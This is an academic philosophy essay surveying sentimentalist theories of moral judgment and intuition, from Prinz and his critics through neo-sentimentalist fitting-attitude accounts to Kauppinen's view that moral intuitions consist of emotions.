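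A reader can reject some of these steps and keep the others. Prinz (2009), in his summary of *The emotional construction of morals*, treats the mental states that make up moral judgments, the properties the judgments refer to, and the origins of the judgments as three separate questions. Here are some of the positions this leaves open:

- Moral facts depend on our responses, but moral judgments are ordinary beliefs about those responses. Cohon's reading of Hume comes close to this.
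- Moral judgments consist of emotions, but these emotions detect facts that do not depend on them.
- Moral facts depend on our responses, but only on those we would have from a suitable standpoint, such as Hume's common point of view. If everybody would respond alike from there, relativism does not follow. (Jake Davis also tried to separate sentimentalism from relativism, in a "Sentimentalist Rebuttal" to Prinz at SIUCC, a 2012 workshop on his work.)
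- Prinz is wrong about how emotions represent things, but relativism is defensible anyway. Erick Ramirez, in *Critical review*, leans this way.

### The argument from necessity and sufficiency

Prinz's main evidence for the psychological part of his theory comes from experiments and from people with brain damage, psychopathy and similar conditions. Daniel Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out the argument like this:

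1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgment.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgment.
3. If emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, then moral judgments consist of emotions.
4. So moral judgments consist of emotions.

Eggers doubts that the data support either of the first two premises, and he argues that the conclusion would not follow even if they did. In a working light bulb, for example, a current through the filament is both necessary and sufficient for light, but the light is not made of current.

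The gap is wider than this. Eggers points out that in practice Prinz defends only a weak version of the second premise, on which emotions can combine with other causes to change people's moral judgments. Many things besides emotions can do that. Emotions could also be necessary in a way that any rationalist would accept. For example, we may need them to understand what hurts other people, which we must know to apply a rule against hurting them.

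Eggers's other main objection is that different emotions affect different verdicts. In Prinz's own experiments, disgust made people harsher about crimes against nature, anger made them harsher about crimes against persons, and happiness strengthened favourable verdicts but not unfavourable ones. Eggers asks which constitution claim this supports. If some moral judgments are disgust, others anger and others happiness, we need to know why they all count as moral judgments when many other cases of disgust, anger and happiness do not.

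Prinz answers this by distinguishing sentiments from emotions. The onlooker's anger at the pickpocket and her guilt over the wallet are both moral judgments because they come from the same moral rule. Anger at a frozen computer does not come from a moral rule, so it is not a moral judgment.

But this answer creates a problem for the second premise, because much of the evidence for that premise comes from experiments in which the emotion is unrelated to the case. In one, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust, and some of them then condemned a man who had done nothing wrong. Prinz says these people made an error, since their disgust did not come from a rule against anything the man did. If their condemnation was still a moral judgment, an emotion does not have to come from a moral rule to make one, and Prinz's answer to Eggers fails. If it was not a moral judgment, the experiment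 does not show that emotions are sufficient for one.

Karen Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, raises a related objection to Prinz's article. She argues that we can credit the hypnotised people with understanding moral concepts only if they would take back their verdict on learning that the hypnosis fully explained it. In her view, genuine moral judgments have to respond to reasons, and a feeling alone does not guarantee that.

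### Constitution as the best explanation

The best reply to Eggers is that Prinz offers constitution as the best explanation of the evidence, as Eggers acknowledges, and never meant the third premise as a logical truth. If moral judgments consist of emotions, we should expect people to feel something when they judge and to judge differently when an experimenter changes their feelings. We should also expect people with severely reduced emotions to have trouble with morality, and moral judgments to motivate people, since emotions do. Someone who thinks the judgment and the emotion are separate must also explain why they are so closely linked.

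This also helps with the objection in *Conceptualizing metaethics*, a commentary on Prinz, that his evidence is too weak to support sentimentalism's claim about what moral judgments must involve. It is true that observing that people feel emotions when they judge does not show that they must, but chemists examined only actual samples of water and reasonably concluded that water consists of H2O.

Unlike the chemists, however, Prinz still faces a serious rival theory. Eggers suggests that moral judgments are beliefs about which emotions or desires would be justified. If so, people would naturally consult their own emotions when judging, so changing those emotions should change their verdicts, and people who feel little for others should judge differently from everyone else. This view accounts for most of the same evidence, and the bored auditor is no problem for it. To favour Prinz's explanation,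 we would need evidence that people who lack the relevant emotions cannot make moral judgments at all, and not merely that they make unusual ones.

The evidence from psychopaths and the evidence from experiments also involve different emotions. Eggers notes that psychologists usually explain the supposed moral deficits of psychopaths by a lack of empathy and compassion, while the experiments that change people's verdicts mostly use disgust, anger and happiness. Prinz denies that empathy is central to moral judgment. He points out that we can condemn incest between consenting adults without having a victim in mind, and that we often condemn tax evasion before we think about who loses by it.

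Prinz also cites an unpublished survey about students in a fraternity. One insists that smoking marijuana is not wrong, but he is disgusted when his friends smoke it and ashamed when he does. Another says it is wrong but feels no disgust when his friends smoke it and would feel no shame if he did. Most respondents thought that each student's real values matched his feelings rather than his words. Prinz infers that ordinary people see a conceptual link between values and emotions. But if a man says the ice on a lake is safe and is too frightened to step onto it, we may well conclude that he does not believe what he says. His fear is good evidence of what he believes about the ice, but it does not follow that the belief consists of fear.

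### Nichols and Sauer

Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role. According to Prinz, Nichols holds that people have a "normative theory", a body of rules without emotional content about what one should and should not do. They also have a separate emotional system that responds with concern when somebody suffers. This system supports a rule against causing harm, but someone can apply the rule without feeling anything. In the theft case, the onlooker judges that the pickpocket did wrong because he broke a rule she accepts. Her concern for the victim may bring the rule to mind, but it is not part of the judgment.

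Nichols supports this with cases in which he thinks one part occurs without the other: psychopaths, who know the rules but lack the concern, and very young children, who have the concern but do not yet know the rules. Prinz objects that any such view would allow emotions and moral judgments to occur separately, which he finds implausible because they go together so regularly. This is a weak argument against Nichols, who claims to have found people in whom they do not go together. Nichols can also easily say that the auditor made a moral judgment, since she applied a rule against fraud.

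Hanno Sauer stays closer to Prinz but gives reason a larger role. On his definition, quoted by Eggers and slightly simplified here, someone makes a moral judgment if and only if she is disposed to an emotional attitude of approval or disapproval, and this attitude causes the judgment in a way she could endorse on reflection if she were fully informed and rational. Sauer calls such responses "educated intuitions". By this definition, the hypnotised people are not making moral judgments if they would disown their disgust on learning where it came from. This is close to what Jones asked for.

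Sauer's view also handles the convinced utilitarian on the footbridge better than Prinz's does. Her horror presumably comes from a moral rule against killing, so on Prinz's theory it is a judgment that pushing is wrong. Prinz then faces the same problem as those who take intuitions to be beliefs, unless he says she is mistaken about what she thinks. Sauer can say her horror is not a moral judgment if she would not endorse it on reflection.

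Eggers makes two main criticisms of Sauer. The first is that Sauer's definition has the emotion causing the judgment, which suggests that the two are different things. I think this is right, and it leaves Sauer without a clear constitution claim. The second is that if a judgment is genuine only when it survives reflection, we cannot tell at the time whether our judgment is genuine. This seems less serious to me, because people do sometimes discover that what they took for a moral objection was only squeamishness. Sauer could avoid the problem by adding that the person must believe, when she judges, that she would endorse her response on reflection. But Eggers replies that if the judgment includes this belief, it is unclear why it also needs the emotion.

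## The view that moral judgments are about which emotions are fitting

Eggers's rival suggestion, that moral judgments are beliefs about which emotions would be justified, is older than his article. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named views of this kind "neo-sentimentalism". On such a view, to judge a trait shameful is to judge that shame about it is fitting, and to judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt is fitting for the person who did it, or that anger is fitting for others. An emotion is fitting when its object has the property that the emotion presents it as having. Neo-sentimentalism is one kind of fitting-attitude account, a theory that explains a value through the attitudes that valuable things merit.

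On this view, someone can judge that anger is fitting without being angry, and can be angry while judging that her anger is not fitting.

### A bad pun and a justified push

Suppose a man laughs helplessly at a feeble pun at two in the morning, but says that it isn't funny and he is just tired. If judging something funny consisted of being amused by it, he would be contradicting himself. A neo-sentimentalist can say that he is amused but judges amusement to be unfitting, which is consistent. Conversely, an editor who has read a good sketch thirty times may feel no amusement and still judge it funny.

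The account also differs from dispositionalism, on which the funny is whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. Jacobson, in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, says that calling a joke funny endorses amusement at it and does not report or predict that anyone is amused. So we can say that a joke isn't funny even if it amuses nearly everyone, and a person with an unusual sense of humour may be the better judge. Neo-sentimentalists doubt that anyone could explain what funny things have in common without mentioning amusement, so they do not conclude that funniness is independent of us, as shape is.

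The convinced utilitarian on the footbridge resembles the man with the pun. She feels horror and guilt when she imagines pushing the heavy man, but she judges that guilt about the push would be unfitting because the push would save four more people than it would kill. Her guilt may count as a judgment that pushing is wrong on Prinz's theory, but it doesn't on the fittingness view. The bored auditor, by contrast, feels no anger at the shell companies but judges that anger at them is fitting. She can make this judgment while bored because it is about anger and does not contain any.

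On the neo-sentimentalist view, the onlooker and the pickpocket can also contradict each other. She thinks his theft merits anger and he thinks it doesn't, and if there is a fact about what merits anger, one of them is mistaken. Prinz argued that the things people condemn have nothing in common except that people condemn them. A neo-sentimentalist can reply that the things people rightly condemn all merit anger.

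One objection is that this view makes moral judgment look rather sophisticated. A four-year-old who says that hitting is wrong may have no views about when anger is fitting. In a commentary on Nichols, D'Arms accepted that young children lack moral concepts even though they can partly use moral language. Nichols replied, in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, that his own simpler account is more plausible. But a child who protests "don't be cross, I didn't do it" already seems to have some idea that anger can be out of place, so the concept of fitting anger may not be as far beyond her as the objection suggests.

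### McDowell, Wiggins and Gibbard

John McDowell and David Wiggins, like Prinz, compare values with colours, and they think that people can be mistaken about either. But they also recognise that valuable things merit a response, whereas red things cause a certain experience in us, and that people argue about value far more than about colour. McDowell thinks that such argument can improve our responses, whereas criticism cannot improve anyone's colour vision.

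Both philosophers hold that neither the emotion nor the value comes first. McDowell calls them siblings. Wiggins thinks that a value and the response to it become "made for each other" through mutual adjustment. For instance, people who were angry about various things might have begun to argue about which of those things deserved anger, and the arguing might have turned some of their anger into resentment, which responds only to wrongs. Wiggins excludes "directive" judgments, such as "this is to be done", from his account, so it may not cover the thought that one must not push the man.

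McDowell also restores some of the link between judgment and motivation that neo-sentimentalism loosens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that a virtuous person sees somebody's need as calling for action, and that competing considerations then no longer count as reasons for her. He denies that anyone could fully share this view of the situation without being moved to act. If he is right, the bored auditor may have reached a correct verdict but does not see the fraud as a virtuous auditor would.

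Allan Gibbard's version concerns wrongness in particular. To think that stealing is wrong, he says, is to think it rational for the thief to feel guilty and for others to resent him, unless he has an excuse such as ignorance. On his account, to think something rational is to accept norms that permit it, and accepting a norm is a motivational state, a tendency to act and feel in ways that one is prepared to defend in discussion. He thinks the capacity to accept norms evolved because it helped our ancestors coordinate by talking.

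So when the auditor judges the fraud wrong, McDowell and Wiggins think she has a belief about what the fraud merits, which may be true or false in the ordinary way. Gibbard thinks she is in a state that does not describe the world, though she need not feel angry at the time. D'Arms and Jacobson have tended to play down this disagreement and stress what the views share. They differ from McDowell and Wiggins in holding that we can understand at least some emotions before we understand the corresponding values.

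### The moralistic fallacy

All these views depend on a notion of fit, which people easily confuse with other things that might make an emotion appropriate. A joke about someone's stammer may be funny even though laughing at it would be cruel. D'Arms and Jacobson argued in 2000 that philosophers often infer that an emotion does not fit its object from the fact that feeling it would be wrong. They call this inference the moralistic fallacy.

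People can make the same mistake with moral emotions. If a man insults you at his wife's funeral, it may be unkind to be angry with him, but it doesn't follow that he did nothing to merit anger.

D'Arms and Jacobson conclude that whether an emotion is fitting does not depend on whether a virtuous person would feel it. A virtuous person may fail to be amused by a funny sexist joke, and she will not envy everyone who is enviable. We may also admire people for emotions that do not fit. Jonas Olson's (2023) review of *Rational Sentimentalism* mentions how they treat the well-known example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They hold that his guilt is unfitting, since he did nothing wrong, but that he is a better man for feeling it.

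In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of reason someone is giving. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine Ben, who is ashamed of his parents because they were poor immigrants. Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say that her remark has no bearing on whether his shame fits. Vida Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, disagrees, because Beth may mean that people with the right values base their self-esteem only on what they are responsible for, and that such people would see Ben's situation accurately and feel no shame. Yao allows that Beth could be wrong about this, but says Beth would then be giving a mistaken reason of the right kind. Yao's reading seems at least as natural as theirs. Whether responsibility bears on the fit of shame depends on how shame presents its object, and the distinction between fit and morality does not settle that.

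### Reasons of the wrong kind

The moralistic fallacy is one instance of the wider wrong-kind-of-reason problem. Many fitting-attitude theorists explain fit as having sufficient reason for the attitude. Roger Crisp imagined a demon who threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat seems to give you an excellent reason to desire the mud, but it doesn't make the mud any more desirable.

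The same problem affects wrongness. Suppose the demon will kill five people unless you feel guilty about having tied your shoelaces this morning. You would have strong reason to feel guilty, if you could, but tying your shoelaces would still not have been wrong. A theory that equates an act's wrongness with sufficient reason to feel guilty about it incorrectly implies that it was.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, some philosophers think the demon's threat is only a reason to try to have the attitude, not a reason to have it. They say something similar about Pascal's wager, in which the rewards of believing in God are supposed to favour belief. This view is plausible for the demon's threat but less plausible for the joke about the stammer, because the cruelty of being amused looks like a reason against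 amusement itself, not merely against trying to be amused.

Another strategy, which Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way adopt in *Fittingness First*, is to treat fit as basic and explain reasons in terms of it, rather than the reverse. The demon's threat is then no problem, since it does not make guilt fitting. But Howard Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, warns that calling the right reasons "reasons of fit" may not help much without a further account of what distinguishes them. If we can tell that the threat is irrelevant to the fit of guilt only by noticing that it is irrelevant to whether the act was wrong, we are using our grasp of wrongness to apply a theory that was supposed to explain wrongness.

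### If guilt is already the thought that one did wrong

The same worry arises about the emotion. In 1939 W. D. Ross objected that admiration includes the thought that its object is good, so we cannot explain goodness as being worthy of admiration. His objection applies to guilt as follows:

1. For an act to be wrong is for guilt about it to be fitting.
2. Guilt about an act consists, at least partly, of the thought that the act was wrong.
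3. That thought is fitting only if the act was wrong.
4. So the account explains wrongness by appealing to wrongness.

The natural reply is to deny the second line and choose an emotion that people can have without the concept of wrongness. Plain anger is a good candidate, since toddlers and apes get angry. But anger also seems to fit many things that are not morally wrong, such as a tactless remark or a forgotten birthday. To find an emotion that fits all and only wrongs, we would have to turn to something like resentment, understood as anger based on moral reasons, which again requires the concept of wrongness.

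So it is hard to make the account both non-circular and informative. If we describe the emotion without moral concepts, we learn little about wrongness in particular from the fact that the emotion is fitting. If we add enough moral content for the emotion to fit only wrongs, we learn nothing new about wrongness from the account.

McDowell and Wiggins accept that the account is circular but think it can still be informative. Jacobson grants that this is somewhat plausible for resentment. If wrongness is what merits resentment and guilt, that helps explain why thoughts about wrongness move us, even if we cannot understand resentment without wrongness. He sees much less value in explaining the funny as what merits amusement and then explaining amusement as finding something funny. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that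 someone who thinks neither the value nor the fittingness of the emotion comes first must also leave unexplained why things are admirable just when admiration fits them, whereas a theorist who explains the value by the fit can explain this.

In *Values and Emotions*, Christine Tappolet (2011) defends a circular account in a different way. She distinguishes a normative version of neo-sentimentalism, on which "appropriate" is a normative concept, from a descriptive one, on which an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the evaluative facts. She prefers the descriptive version, partly because it deals better with wrong kinds of reason. A demon's threat does not make guilt correspond to the facts about shoelaces. She admits that the account is circular but says that it is still instructive if we understand it epistemically. Presumably she means that we can find out whether an act has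 a certain value by considering whether the matching emotion is appropriate, even if we could not define the value that way.

This is a good reply to the charge that the circle is useless, but it gives up much of what made neo-sentimentalism distinctive. A rationalist who thinks acts are wrong independently of our emotions can agree that guilt is appropriate when it corresponds to the facts, and even that it helps us discover them.

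### Rational sentimentalism without wrongness

D'Arms and Jacobson avoid the dilemma over wrongness by not offering a fitting-emotion account of it. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), they defend such an account only for what they call the sentimental values, which include the funny, the disgusting, the shameful and the fearsome. They think these values matter to ordinary people at least as much as right and wrong do, but that moral philosophers have neglected them.

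The theory starts from a provisional list of thirteen "natural emotions", which includes fear, anger, disgust, guilt, shame and amusement. Each is supposed to occur in all cultures and to have a characteristic motivation, though its triggers vary between cultures. Fear motivates people to avoid a threat, whether by running, freezing or kicking. The theory's proponents can identify fear by what it makes people do, so they do not need to claim that it contains the belief that something is dangerous. They can therefore say that a nervous passenger is afraid while knowing that the plane is safe, without attributing contradictory beliefs to her.

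They then work out an emotion's appraisal, meaning how it evaluates its object, from its goal, its typical causes, how it feels and what it disposes people to do. They conclude that anger appraises something as an offence, though people can still disagree about which things are offences. When an emotion fits, it gives us reasons to act as well as to feel, so a shameful trait gives its owner some reason to conceal it. These reasons apply to human beings, not to every possible rational agent, and they can conflict with moral reasons.

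They use the myth of Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that the Greek fleet could succeed at Troy, to argue that wrongness is not the same as guilt-worthiness. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, they say, guilt still fits because he betrayed his own child. They infer that guilt presents an act as either a personal betrayal or a wrong, and that guilt fits an act of either kind.

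Olson suggests a way for moral sentimentalists to resist the Agamemnon case: every betrayal may be wrong as far as it goes, even when something more important justifies it. The killing of Iphigenia was then wrong, and merited guilt, considered as the killing of a daughter, but not considered as the killing of a daughter to secure the fleet's success. This restores the match between guilt and wrongness, but it implies that one act can merit guilt under one description and not under another. The Agamemnon case is also of limited use for the footbridge case, since the heavy man is a stranger and pushing him betrays no personal tie. But even without the Agamemnon case, D'Arms and Jacobson could not use their account of guilt to explain wrongness without circularity, because on that account, guilt presents some acts as wrongs.

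Critics have also questioned the theory of emotion. Olson notes that D'Arms and Jacobson find it hard to name a goal for joy or sorrow, both on their list. They say that anger aims at retaliation, which sounds perverse when applied to parents who are cross with their children. They can reply that decent people are often unaware of their retaliatory motives, but Olson asks whether attributing hidden motives to these parents is any more charitable than attributing contradictory beliefs to the nervous passenger.

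A more serious objection concerns the step from human nature to reasons. D'Arms and Jacobson defend fitting anger by arguing that our concern with what people do, and why, is both deep and wide. A concern is deep if getting rid of it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if many different commitments and tendencies reflect it. Olson replies that hostility to outsiders may be deep and wide too. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, but Olson sees no reason why it could not also undermine the desire to retaliate. Yao thinks they seem to commit the naturalistic fallacy by deriving what we have reason to care about from what we naturally care about. She also suggests a more modest reading, on which facts about human nature only limit what a moral theory can require of people. That reading is easier to accept, but it would not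 show that anything merits anger.

Yao's other objections bear more directly on circularity. She thinks D'Arms and Jacobson must rely on their own ethical views about when anger is appropriate to decide that it appraises its object as an offence, rather than as a wrongdoing or an obstruction. She traces the difficulty to McDowell's idea that nobody can grasp a concept such as "shameful" from outside the values and practices that give it its point. If she is right, even D'Arms and Jacobson's account of the sentimental values does not start from facts about emotion alone. She also objects that the list omits gratitude, love and hope, although people argue about when these are called for just as they do about anger.

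Selim Berker, in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025), asks why D'Arms and Jacobson restrict themselves to the sentimental values. He also challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning those responses. For example, if fear is fitting whenever something is likely to harm us, the fearsome might not depend on fear. Oded Na'aman, in *The alchemists* (2025), doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can both ground certain values in facts about human sentiments and treat facts about those values as fundamental.

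### Where this leaves intuitions

Neo-sentimentalism is a view about moral judgments and is compatible with more than one account of moral intuitions. On one such account, an intuition is a quick judgment that an emotion is fitting. A convinced utilitarian whose intuitions conflict with her theory would then be contradicting herself, just as she would if intuitions were beliefs.

The more natural option is to identify her intuition with the emotion she feels, and her judgment with her view about whether the emotion fits. Her intuition can then persist even when she judges otherwise, just as someone can stay amused by a pun she thinks is bad. McDowell's remark that admiration represents its object as having a certain property suits this option. The option suits D'Arms and Jacobson's account less well, since they hold that a spectator's anger presents the push as an offence, and they leave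 the question of which offences are wrong to ethics.

But some intuitions may involve no emotion at the time. A doctor might hear that a colleague has faked a consent form, and it might strike her at once that anger is called for, though she is too tired to feel any. Her impression is immediate and not inferred, so it looks like an intuition. It is about an emotion but doesn't consist of one, and Huemer could describe it as an intellectual seeming. Neo-sentimentalists can count both her impression and the utilitarian's horror as intuitions, but then the constitution claim is true of only some intuitions, and it needs support from outside their theory of judgment.

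## Kauppinen's view that emotions are how wrongness appears to us

The constitution claim needs support beyond neo-sentimentalism, and Kauppinen offers some in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*. He argues that when the push strikes a reader as wrong, her impression consists of an emotion. His view can accommodate the bored auditor because he takes moral judgments to be ordinary beliefs. She has a moral belief about the shell companies but no moral intuition. In a companion paper, *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) sums up the view: "for something to seem wrong is for it to feel wrong".

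### From seeming wrong to feeling wrong

Kauppinen thinks that intuitions about logic and morality are both seemings, and that both make believing feel appropriate because they seem to show how things are. Someone may be quite certain that Rome is the capital of Italy, but she doesn't just see that it must be, the way she sees that nothing could be both blue and yellow all over.

He also finds two differences, one of which is in how moral intuitions feel. Kauppinen came to have the intuition that torture is wrong as a teenager, while reading descriptions of it in Holocaust literature, and the experience gripped him in a way that seeing the validity of an inference does not. Moral intuitions also feel different from each other. A man's impression that he did wrong by paying for sex may not feel much like his impression that torture is wrong.

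The other difference is that moral intuitions can move people to act without help from their beliefs. Kauppinen is fairly convinced that giving money to street beggars does more harm than good. But when he passes one in the rain who asks politely, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels a pull to do it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, and sets out to do so, but when he meets the slave-catchers he lies to protect Jim. Kauppinen explains the lie by saying that turning Jim in did not seem right to Huck, despite what he believed.

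The argument built on these differences runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral intuitions are seemings that often have a rich and varied feel and can motivate by themselves.
2. If they were intellectual seemings, they would differ from intuitions about logic only in what they are about.
3. A difference in what a state is about does not explain a difference in how it feels or in whether it motivates.
4. An emotion that comes from a moral sentiment presents its object as wrong, has a feel of its own, and motivates.
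5. So the best explanation is that moral intuitions consist of such emotions.

Kauppinen supports the third premise by comparing belief with desire. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain have the same content, so they must differ in attitude. He also assumes, with Hume, that a purely cognitive state cannot move anyone to act. Emotions can both represent the world and motivate, so they fit the description well. If the man who paid for sex is ashamed, his shame explains why what he did seems wrong to him and why he hides from other people and takes another shower.

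The third premise is open to doubt, even for a reader who accepts Hume's view of motivation. Suppose one patient learns that the lump under her skin is a cyst and another learns that hers is a tumour. Their beliefs differ only in content, but the second patient feels much worse and will do much more. We explain this by the dread her belief arouses, without concluding that the belief consists of dread. An intellectualist can say the same about torture. The beggar example doesn't settle the matter either. Kauppinen's belief can't be what arouses the pull he feels, since he believes the opposite, but an intellectual seeming might arouse it. To rule this out, he needs the claim that the feeling itself presents the act as wrong, and much of his case depends on that claim.

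Kauppinen's distinction between intuitions and beliefs helps with Hume's difficulty over people who admit a duty but feel no pull towards it. Kauppinen can say that intuitions always motivate to some degree, while beliefs need not. Moral belief and motivation usually go together because the same emotion both motivates a person and attracts her to the matching belief. When she adopts a moral belief on someone else's testimony, she may lack the motivation to act on it.

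It also means Kauppinen does not have to defend everything psychologists have said about gut reactions. In *What is sentimentalism?* (2019), he grants the philosopher Joshua May's point that many claims about how far emotion causes moral judgment are overblown, but thinks May's evidence is compatible with many of the main philosophical arguments for sentimentalism.

### What makes a sentiment moral

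A driver's irritation at a slow car does not present slow driving as morally wrong, so Kauppinen has to say which sentiments produce moral intuitions. He cannot say that a sentiment is moral because it contains a moral belief, since intuitions are supposed to be starting points for such beliefs.

His answer has two elements, a disposition to blame and what he calls a normative expectation that everyone share this disposition. He resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, so he is disposed to blame them, but he does not expect anyone else to resent them. When someone cuts in front of him, he is disposed to blame the driver and expects everyone to share this disposition. The expectation is a further disposition to blame people who do not blame the driver and to praise people who do, not a prediction or a belief that others ought to be angry. It is also independent of authority,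 meaning that he does not have it merely because others expect it of him, as he might with a dress code.

When this expectation is active, his anger presents the driver's behaviour as calling for anger from anybody, not merely as offensive to him. Kauppinen borrows the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff's comparison between having an intuition and hearing a melody, which is not any single note. In the same way, anger at the driver and irritation with an indifferent passenger can together make up the experience of the driver having done wrong.

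This account handles the snob about clothes better than Prinz's does. His contempt probably depends on what other fashionable people expect of him, so it fails the test of independence from authority. A music lover is harder to exclude. He may look down on people who enjoy a sentimental song, and on their friends for not minding, without caring what anyone thinks of his taste. Kauppinen could reply that contempt for bad taste is not blame, or appeal to a second mark of moral sentiments, that people characteristically feel them from Hume's common point of view. He relies more heavily on impartiality in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, where he ties moral attitudes to impartial sympathy but admits that we do not always reach our moral judgments that way.

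This test makes Huck a less convenient example. His discomfort at betraying Jim moves him, but for it to manifest a moral sentiment, he must also be disposed to blame people who would not feel it, and Kauppinen gives no sign that Huck is. Perhaps Huck is simply fond of Jim. If so, the story shows an emotion overriding a moral belief, which nobody denies can happen, but not a moral seeming overriding one.

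Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, describes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's hypothesis about where such an expectation might have come from. On this hypothesis, early humans who had to forage together came to resent a partner who took more than his share, and as part of this resentment they assumed that the partner would have resented the same thing in their place. Later, when groups competed with each other, people came to feel indignation as something that any of "us" would feel. The hypothesis is controversial, and it would explain only an expectation about members of one's own group, not one about everyone.

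### Intuitions without emotion

The usual objection to Kauppinen's view is that people can have moral intuitions while feeling nothing. In reply, he first sets aside what he calls formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Most people find this obvious and are unmoved by it. But it does not tell them which things are good, and even a nihilist, who thinks nothing is good or bad, could agree to it. Kauppinen thinks it is the same kind of impression as the corresponding one about "bigger". His theory is only about substantive intuitions, which concern what is right or wrong, good or bad, where this is not true by definition.

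Michael Milona's *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* uses a similar restriction to answer a puzzle from Simon Blackburn. Two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, and it is hard to see how we could learn this from our emotions. Milona replies that this is arguably a conceptual truth, and sentimentalists can say we know it the way we know other conceptual truths. The division is sensible, but it doesn't help with the footbridge case, because the intuition that pushing is wrong is substantive rather than conceptual.

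For substantive intuitions, Kauppinen points out that the same sentiment can show itself in different ways. A person who likes chocolate ice cream may be delighted while eating some, feel a brief, mild preference for it, or just be inclined to stop at the freezer in the supermarket. Someone's disapproval of violence may show itself as indignation when she sees a beating, or as one of Hume's calm passions, with very little noticeable feeling. Kauppinen counts the calm passion as an intuition because it still presents the beating as wrong. This is in slight tension with his view that an emotion presents its object as wrong through how it feels, because a calm passion involves so little feeling. But he could reply that a faint feeling is enough, just as a faint smell of gas can make it seem that there is a leak.

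Sometimes even a faint feeling is missing. Kauppinen imagines that he has read about the footbridge case 468 times and no longer responds with even the calmest passion. He accepts that he would then lack the intuition that pushing the man is wrong. He might still have an "intuitive attraction", an inclination to believe that it is wrong, which comes from a sentiment that would produce the emotion in suitable circumstances. His companion paper adds that the inclination must belong to a pattern that includes real emotions. The jaded reader must be someone who does or would feel anger or guilt in other cases where one person uses another as a mere means. The tired doctor, who sees at once that her colleague's faked consent form calls for anger, would also have an intuitive attraction, provided she would have been angry after a night's sleep.

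Oddly, this implies that the people who have thought longest about the footbridge case may no longer have any intuition about it. Kauppinen says that intuitive attractions support beliefs less strongly than seemings do, so the 468th reading would support a belief about the case less strongly than the first. He could soften this result by saying that the jaded reader remembers how the push used to seem to her and can rely on that memory, much as a witness relies on her memory of what she saw.

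A more serious worry is that Williamson takes intuitions to be just such intuitive attractions, conscious inclinations to believe something. If the jaded reader can base a judgment on such an inclination, a follower of Williamson will say that the first-time reader has the same inclination and, in addition, feels horror. Kauppinen has to insist that the push's wrongness seems present to the first-time reader in a way that it no longer does to the jaded one. That may well match many people's experience, but it again relies on introspection and will not persuade Williamson.

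### The bold reply and the modest reply

Kauppinen allows that intuitions about logic involve no emotion and that moral ones can be very calm. This raises the question of why moral intuitions are not intellectual seemings that emotions often accompany. Hossein Dabbagh's *Feeling Good* defends roughly this view, holding that intuitions are intellectual seemings and that emotions are separate, perception-like states that support them. Kauppinen has two replies, one bold and one modest.

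The bold reply starts from a contrast between danger and disgustingness. Danger depends on how likely something is to cause harm, so a frozen pond can seem dangerous to a person who is not afraid of it. (This puts Kauppinen closer to Berker than to D'Arms and Jacobson, who think that we cannot explain the fearsome without mentioning fear.) Disgustingness, however, is a response-dependent property. Someone who cannot feel disgust may work out that rotten meat is disgusting, or take other people's word for it, but the meat will not strike him as disgusting. Similarly, a person with no sense of humour can believe that *The Simpsons* is funny, even though it never seems funny to him.

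Kauppinen then supposes that wrongness is also response-dependent. Perhaps an act is wrong if and only if anyone who took up the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it when done without a sufficient excuse. If so, he argues, nothing can seem wrong to a person unless her own disapproval shows itself, and the emotion is both necessary and sufficient for the intuition.

Kauppinen offers this only as a supposition, and anyone who thinks that wrongness does not depend on our responses will reject it. Eggers would add that being necessary and sufficient for something is not the same as constituting it. Even if we grant both points, the proposed definition makes wrongness depend on what people would endorse from a certain standpoint, and it is not obvious that only a person's own disapproval can make this apparent to her. An experienced comedian can tell at once that a line is funny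 without being amused by it. Perhaps an experienced judge of character can likewise tell at once what people would condemn from the common point of view without feeling anything herself.

Kauppinen discusses a similar case in his companion paper, where a referee asked whether a psychopath with no moral sentiments might still find that murder seems worse than lying. He answers that this is possible, but that it would be a "social intuition", a sense that moralists would disapprove of murder more. That answer fits a person who has only noticed what other people happen to condemn, but it is less convincing for a person who senses what those people would condemn if they were informed and impartial, because that is how Kauppinen himself defines wrongness.

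The modest reply is that some moral intuitions consist of emotions and others may be intellectual seemings. Kauppinen thinks this would be untidy but still interesting, since emotions would be among the basic sources of moral knowledge.

This concession gives up the general claim that moral intuitions are emotions. It also weakens the argument for that claim, because Kauppinen recommended his account partly on the grounds that it explains moral intuitions through emotions, which already exist, without adding a special kind of intellectual state. He loses that advantage once he allows the intellectual state for some moral intuitions. He also can no longer infer, from the fact that a reader is horrified and the push seems wrong to her, that her horror is itself the appearance of wrongness. She might have an intellectual intuition with horror alongside it. He answers that he has already shown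 that moral emotions present acts as wrong, so they cannot merely accompany the intuition. If he is right, the modest view survives, but it then depends entirely on his account of how emotions represent things.

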